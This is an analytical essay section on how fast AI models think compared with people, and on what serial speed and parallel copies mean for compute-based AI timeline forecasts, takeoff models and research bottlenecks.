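Conversational English runs at about 150 words a minute, or a little over three tokens a second. Zheng and Meister give a reading speed of 28 to 45 characters a second, which is between 7 and 11 tokens. Epoch AI says that providers once considered 10 tokens a second, roughly "human reading speed", fast enough, but that this standard stopped making sense when models began to write long chains of reasoning that people don't read.

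By this measure, GPT-5.6 Sol writes about 16 times as fast as a person speaks on the standard tier and over 200 times as fast on Ultrafast. Gemma on the LPX is about a thousand times as fast. Counting sequential steps gives ratios of a similar size. A hundred-layer model producing 54 tokens a second runs through 5,400 layers a second, which is 27 times Feldman and Ballard's limit of 200 neural steps a second for the brain. At Ultrafast speed the ratio is 375. A layer isn't equivalent to a neural step, but both comparisons give ratios thousands of times lower than the ratio of clock speeds.

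Tokens are a poor unit of thought. A token may be a comma or the decisive step in a proof, and a person can think for several minutes and say one word. Models also use different numbers of tokens for the same problem, so a model that generates tokens faster may still finish later if it uses more of them.

The 2024 essay argues for comparing total computation. It assumes that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s, enough to run the language models of the time at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second, and concludes that there was "no meaningful sense" in which models thought faster than people. That conclusion is too strong, because models were already much faster than people at producing a page of text. Total computation determines how much work a machine can do in a day, perhaps as a fleet of many AI workers, but someone waiting for a single answer cares about latency.

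Time per completed task avoids most of these problems. It includes wandering, failed attempts and waiting for other programs, and it applies equally well to people. Er reports two such tests. On GDP-Val, a benchmark of professional office work, Ultrafast finished tasks 5.6 times as fast as the standard tier, although it generates tokens up to 14 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, we would expect this if about 12% of the original time went to things other than generating tokens, such as running programs. If that time stayed the same, even infinitely fast token generation would make the tasks only about nine times as fast.

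In the other test, Ultrafast answered the 2,500 expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam in just over 11 hours, or 16 seconds per question. Claude Fable 5, a rival model from Anthropic, took 78 hours, or nearly two minutes per question. Ultrafast therefore finished about 7 times as fast, while Er's comparison of their token speeds gives a ratio of 11. Cerebras, which sells the hardware, ran both tests itself, but it had no reason to understate the speedup on finished tasks.

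A comparison of task times also needs a standard of quality. In the comments on the 2024 essay, one participant claimed that whenever AI can do a task at all, it does it far faster than people. The reply was that people tend to say AI can do something only once it does it at a useful speed. In 1997, chess programs on home computers could match the best human players only if they had vastly more time. Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov that year, needed a supercomputer to play that well at tournament speed. Anyone judging by tournament games would have said that home computers couldn't play at that level, even though they could with enough time.

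When a model runs faster, the other parts of a task account for more of the remaining delay. OpenAI expects Ultrafast to let its researchers run several rounds of experiments in a working day instead of leaving a batch to run overnight. That will work for experiments that spend most of their time on a model's reading and writing, but a faster model won't shorten an eight-hour training run on a cluster.

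## Forecasts: what speed and parallelism change about AI timelines

Some forecasts of human-level AI start with an estimate of brain-equivalent compute, the amount of computing such an AI might need. They then use the trend in how much computing people can afford to estimate the year when that amount will be affordable. Hans Moravec published a forecast of this kind in 1988, and the most detailed one appeared in 2020.

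### From brain compute to a date

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) used his retina-based estimate that matching the brain would take 10^14 instructions a second, or 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second). The largest supercomputers of the time ran at a few million MIPS, and he expected their successors to exceed 100 million within a decade. But he doubted that anyone would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to do what any person can do. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense only when a computer of that power cost about $1,000.

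We can roughly reconstruct his date. Twenty million dollars for three million MIPS is 150 MIPS per $1,000, so the price had to halve about 19 times. Moravec reports that computing capacity doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. Those rates give 2037, 2027 and 2017, and he settled on the 2020s.

He counts all instructions equally, whichever processor runs them. For instance, programs that found objects in a cluttered scene took about an hour at 10 MIPS, so he lists the task as needing 10,000 MIPS, which would cut the time to 3.6 seconds. That figure is correct if the extra instructions come from a faster processor, or if the work divides evenly among a thousand processors. The assumption is probably harmless for vision, which is highly parallel.

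In 1998 much of the growth in MIPS still came from faster clocks. Clock speeds levelled off at a few gigahertz in the mid-2000s, and most of the growth since then has come from more parallelism. The hardware still arrived roughly when Moravec predicted. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a $1,600 graphics card from 2022, does about 8 × 10^13 floating-point operations a second, using more than 16,000 arithmetic circuits at once. But it has only 24 gigabytes of memory. Moravec thought a brain-like machine would need 100 terabytes, or one byte per synapse, about 4,000 times as much.

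In his 2001 forecast, Ray Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power in 2023 and ten billion times as much in 2049, which requires computing power per dollar to double about every nine months. The numbers of neurons and connections measure parallelism, while the rate per connection measures serial speed. Their product could equally describe a single circuit that performs 2 × 10^16 steps per second, one after another, which no known technology could build.

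### The biological anchors

Both forecasts leave out training. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to include it in a 2020 draft report on "biological anchors". She asked when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

Cotra's main anchors start with the brain's compute, which she uses to estimate the operations a model would need for each "subjective second", the equivalent of one second of human thought. She multiplies this by an estimate of how much experience the model would need in training. In a simple version, the lifetime anchor, a brain running at 10^15 operations a second performs about 10^24 operations in its first 30 years. Another anchor adds up the computation in all animal nervous systems throughout evolution, most of it in roundworms. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking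 Bioanchors*, Cotra gave the anchors a combined weight of 90% and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low.

A model that learns from tasks lasting a subjective day needs 86,400 times as much computation per example as one that learns from tasks lasting a subjective second. Cotra therefore considered several task lengths, from seconds to years. She compared the totals with a projection of how much compute a developer could afford, based on chip prices, spending and improvements in algorithms.

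Cotra (2022) recalls in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* that the exercise gave a chance of about 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050. It also left a chance of more than 20% that the date would fall after 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*.

This method ignores serial speed from the first step, because a subjective second has no fixed length on a clock. A model meets the requirement equally well whether it takes a minute or a millisecond to think for one subjective second. Cotra's projection then calculates the cost of training from the number of operations, as though a developer could always finish a larger run by buying more chips.

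That second assumption fails for large enough runs. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that latency rules out three-month training runs above about 2 × 10^31 operations, however many chips are used. Cotra's central estimate of the requirement was roughly 10^35 operations with 2020 algorithms, about 5,000 times that limit. Better algorithms would lower the requirement, and if they halved it every two and a half years until 2050, it would fall about four-thousandfold and end up near the limit. So this failure may have little effect on the median forecast, but reaching the higher anchors would require longer runs, larger batches or faster connections between chips, as well as more money.

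### What a tenfold error costs

Estimates of the brain's compute differ by factors of thousands, and it seems natural to conclude that a date calculated from them must be worthless. But growth in computing is exponential, so the effect on the date can be small. If affordable compute grows by a factor g each year, a requirement that is ten times higher delays the date by

log(10)/log(g) years.

| Growth in affordable compute | Delay if the requirement is 10 times higher | Delay if it is 10,000 times higher |
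|---|---|---|
| Doubling every two years | 6.6 years | 27 years |
| Fivefold a year | 1.4 years | 5.7 years |
| 10.7-fold a year | 1.0 year | 3.9 years |

Carlsmith's mechanistic estimates of the compute needed to match the human brain span a factor of 10,000. Compute would take about 27 years to grow by that factor if it doubled every two years, but less than six years if it grew fivefold each year.

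The last row of the table uses recent data. Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, reports John Crox's 2025 review of the parameters in Cotra's forecast and a later model by Tom Davidson. According to the Epoch AI figures Crox used, the compute in the largest training runs grew 3.6-fold a year, and better algorithms tripled what each operation could achieve each year. Multiplying the two gives a combined annual growth of about 10.7-fold.

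Cotra had been close on spending and chip prices but assumed that algorithms improved by about 30% a year instead of 200%. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because she expected progress on a less well-defined goal to be harder. Researchers later found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on easy ones such as matching the 2012 program. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, the predicted date of human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

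So the growth rate contributed more to the forecast's error than the brain estimate did. Astral Codex Ten adds that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a human brain with a task length of hours to days, barely changes Cotra's result.

This argument holds only if fast growth lasts until compute reaches the requirement. If fivefold annual growth stopped when compute was still a factor of ten short, and compute then doubled every two years, the remaining growth would take 6.6 years instead of 1.4. Spending cannot outgrow the economy for long, so a slowdown matters most for the high anchors.

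The table also measures growth in throughput. In Erdil's calculations, the top speed of a single copy of a model rose by only 45% between Nvidia's 2017 and 2022 chips. At that rate, a tenfold gain in serial speed would take about 31 years. Chips that keep a model's weights beside their arithmetic circuits have since far exceeded this trend, but they need a lot of hardware. Still, if human-level AI needed more sequential steps per second than chips could run, a forecast based on total operations would give the wrong date even if its operation count were right.

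### Does the brain tell us anything about the machine?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2021 that forecasters should discard brain-based estimates. A brain runs on about 20 watts, he pointed out, yet nobody predicts that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy in entirely different ways. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that people take comparisons of computation seriously only because they don't know how either one turns computation into thought.

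Serial speed is one of his main examples, since a fast serial machine can do a slow parallel one's work but often not the reverse. Running a spreadsheet on 100-hertz processors might take a billion of them, but that would not show that spreadsheets require that much computing. A skilled designer who can run a billion operations one after another in a second should therefore be able to build a mind that uses fewer operations than a brain.

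The asymmetry is real, but it helps current AI systems less than he suggests. Language models run through thousands of layers a second, not a billion steps, and get most of their computing power from width.

Yudkowsky also objected that the compute needed for human-level AI depends on how much people know about building it, and that nobody can plot that knowledge on a graph. He expected developers to find a different method before they could afford the one whose compute needs Cotra had estimated.

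Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defends a more modest use of the report in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard. But he argues that if a brute-force method would work and somebody can afford it by a certain year, human-level AI should exist by about that year, through that method or a cheaper one. A better algorithm, including one that uses serial speed, would only make the date earlier.

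In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky also responds to the comparison with an anchor based on power consumption. He would take such an anchor seriously if AI performance had risen steadily with energy use, and if machines had begun to match insects when they used about as much energy as insects. He thinks these patterns have held for computation. He adds that scientists have more reason to expect their software to roughly match the brain's efficiency in using computation than to expect their hardware to match its energy efficiency.

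This reply depends on the brute-force method working. Yudkowsky doubted it, and guessed that the abilities of a GPT-style model scaled up to brain size would level off not far beyond GPT-3's. That guess now looks wrong, although current models also rely on training methods that the original GPT models didn't use. The bounding argument has held up better, but an upper bound around 2050 does little to help someone decide whether to prepare for 2030.

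Critics still disagree about whether the last few years support Cotra or Yudkowsky. Astral Codex Ten argues that scaling continued much as Cotra assumed and that no new paradigm overturned it. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that the change Yudkowsky had in mind came when developers began letting models reason at length before answering. It estimates that GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before.

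If that is right, much of the recent progress came from longer chains of sequential steps, which Cotra's totals do not measure. A commenter on the same post cautions that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace many factors of ten in training compute.

The post also explains that a chain of rough guesses can work when no single guess is too far off. If an estimate multiplies five numbers, each wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the result is typically off by a factor of about five. But one number that is wrong by a factor of a million ruins the result, and averaging several estimates with the same fault does not fix it. This criticism is fair for the evolution anchor but less so for the brain estimate, whose errors are large but probably limited.

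### How forecasters work in 2026

Most prominent forecasts now start from what AI systems can do. METR, a non-profit that tests them, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Forecasters extend the trend in time horizons to the task length they think matters.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses these measurements to predict when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. It defines this as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts slightly earlier again, and added to the evidence AI companies' revenue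 and *uplift*, the amount by which AI speeds up its users' work.

The group's model still contains a compute requirement, but time horizons determine it, and brain estimates no longer enter the calculation directly. Brain estimates are also absent from the seven exhibits in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, which include revenue, METR's graph and a mathematical breakthrough. Cotra, who now works at METR, writes in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the software engineering forecasts she made that January already seem much too conservative.

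Time horizons also have weaknesses. In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Time horizons also don't measure how quickly a model works. If a task takes a person 16 hours, a model that finishes it in ten minutes gets the same score as one that takes a week.

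### Many slow copies or a few fast ones

Speed becomes more important once human-level AI exists. A company with a fixed number of chips can then choose between running many copies of its AI slowly and running fewer copies fast.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom defines a *speed superintelligence* as a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. He writes that a brain emulation running 10,000 times faster than a biological brain could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times biological speed, it would do about a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. He contrasts this with *collective superintelligence*, which combines many lesser minds and works best on problems that can be divided into parts.

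His speeds are far beyond anything that has run so far. The fastest simulation of the cortical microcircuit, which covers one square millimetre of cortex, reached 22.7 times biological speed. A very fast mind would also find the rest of the world slow. If a message takes a tenth of a second to cross an ocean and return, a mind running at 10,000 times human speed would experience the wait as about 17 minutes.

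In *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a society of brain emulations, the economist Robin Hanson expects emulations to run anywhere from a million times slower than people to a million times faster, with cost roughly proportional to speed across most of that range. His typical emulation runs about a thousand times faster than a person. Proportional cost makes sense because the brain does so much of its computation in parallel. Twice as many processors can therefore run one emulation nearly twice as fast, until communication between them limits the speedup.

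Memory requirements can make one fast emulation much cheaper than many slow ones. Storing one model with 10^14 synapses takes about 2,080 chips, which have enough memory bandwidth to run it 42 times faster than biology, provided the network between them can deliver the spikes in time. Running 42 copies at biological speed would take 42 times as many chips if each copy learned different things and so had its own weights.

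The economics are the opposite for language models, because copies of the same model can share each reading of the weights, and running them faster raises the cost of each token. A forecast that applies Hanson's cost structure for emulations to language models will underestimate the cost of running them fast.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, specifies both how many copies of an AI are running and how fast they think. In March 2027, a fictional company runs 200,000 copies of an AI called Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed. By September it has 300,000 copies of a successor that think about 50 times as fast as people, so each does nearly a year of human thinking every week.

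Those speeds look modest next to that of GPT-5.6 Sol on the commercial Ultrafast tier, which already writes over 200 times as fast as a person speaks. However, generating tokens faster speeds up whole tasks by a smaller factor, and the scenario requires hundreds of thousands of copies to run at high speed at once.

### The parallelism penalty

Ten researchers rarely get ten times as much done as one. They duplicate each other's work, wait for each other's results and spend time explaining what they have found. Models of *takeoff*, the period when AI speeds up its own development, often represent this with a formula such as

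research output = speed × copies^λ,

where λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1. The smaller λ is, the more output the researchers lose by working in parallel. Each arrangement in the table below does the same total amount of thinking.

| Copies | Speed of each | Output if λ = 0.5 | Output if λ = 0.7 | Output if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 100 | 631 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 316 | 1,259 | 10,000 |
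| 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 2,512 | 10,000 |

Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, written for Open Philanthropy, applies this kind of penalty to research and development, with a default exponent of 0.7. The AI Futures model applies one to coding labour. Unlike Amdahl's law, the formula has no ceiling, so adding copies always helps a little.

The table assumes that a token costs the same at every speed, which is generous to the fast copies. OpenAI's Fast tier runs up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the price per token, so each fast copy costs five times as much per hour. A budget for 1,000 standard copies would pay for 200 fast ones. With an exponent of 0.5, output rises from 32 to 35. With an exponent of 0.7, it falls from 126 to 102. At those prices, then, whether speed is worth buying depends on an exponent that nobody knows precisely. (Prices may also differ from what the service costs OpenAI to run.)

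The evidence for the exponent λ comes mostly from economics. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that keeping up the usual doubling of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This could be because of crowding or because the easy improvements came first. The data do not distinguish between these explanations, so choosing a value for λ is largely a matter of judgement.

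Human research is also an uncertain guide to copies of an AI. A field that grows quickly may have to hire less talented people, whereas every copy is as able as the first and can share what it knows almost at once. That suggests a higher exponent. But identical copies may have the same ideas and make the same mistakes, which suggests a lower one. No human laboratory has had researchers who think ten times faster, so nobody has tested the formula's assumption that output rises in direct proportion to speed.

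Small-scale experiments with language models offer a more direct test, but their results conflict. Sharma and Chopra found that successive revision worked better, while Ghosal and colleagues found that parallel attempts did. The penalty therefore seems to vary with the task, and a single exponent for all research is at best an average. These tests also lasted minutes and used simple voting, so they are a poor guide to how thousands of copies would perform if they could divide up a project and talk to each other.

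The exponent also affects whether AI progress can speed itself up. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, compares the process to a nuclear reaction, whose growth depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces. Progress accelerates if each improvement in AI leads to a larger one, and dies out if it leads to a smaller one. Yudkowsky argues that history is a poor guide to the size of this return, because people have never been able to use the gains from science to speed up their own neurons.

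In the formula, doubling a research workforce's speed doubles its output, while doubling the number of copies raises output by only 41% if λ is 0.5. Chips have recently gained far more throughput than serial speed, so most of the reinvested gains would go into copies unless hardware makers changed course.

### When thinking is not the bottleneck

Research also needs experiments, which take chips and time. If an AI laboratory spends half its time waiting for experiments to finish, researchers who think infinitely fast would only double its speed. To a mind running 30 times faster than a person, an eight-hour training run feels like ten days.

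*AI 2027* takes much of this into account. In its scenario, 50,000 AI coders working at 30 times human speed make algorithms improve only about four times as fast as before, because of bottlenecks and diminishing returns to coding. Later, 300,000 copies of a successor model raise the pace to about 50 times the original, with compute for experiments as the main constraint. Sceptics such as Ege Erdil think this constraint is tighter, because past progress came from growth in both compute and research effort, and a large increase in one may achieve little without the other.

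Davidson replied in 2025 that researchers with plenty of thinking time can get more from the same chips by testing ideas on smaller models, catching mistakes before a run starts and stopping unpromising runs early. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. The AI Futures model includes part of this argument. It combines coding labour with compute to estimate how many experiments a company can run, and adjusts for *research taste*, the skill of choosing experiments worth running.

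In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland imagined an AI company with the usual total amount of computing for its experiments but far fewer researchers and only a week to do a year's work. Most people would expect such a company to make much less progress. If so, they argued, a company with far more researchers and decades of thinking time should make much more. The first claim is persuasive, but the second doesn't necessarily follow. Today's companies may already be near the point where more thinking adds little, even if having much less would slow them considerably.

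Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether research labour can substitute for compute. In their basic model, it could do so fairly easily. When they accounted for experiments on frontier models needing more compute as the models grow, they found instead that labour and compute had to increase together. The data cover so few companies, and the two results differ so much, that either could be right.

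Waiting is less wasteful for an AI than for a person, because a paused copy doesn't need to occupy a processor. The company can save the copy's state and use the chips to run another copy or the experiment itself. That keeps throughput high while experiments run, but work on the next idea in the chain still can't start until the result is in.
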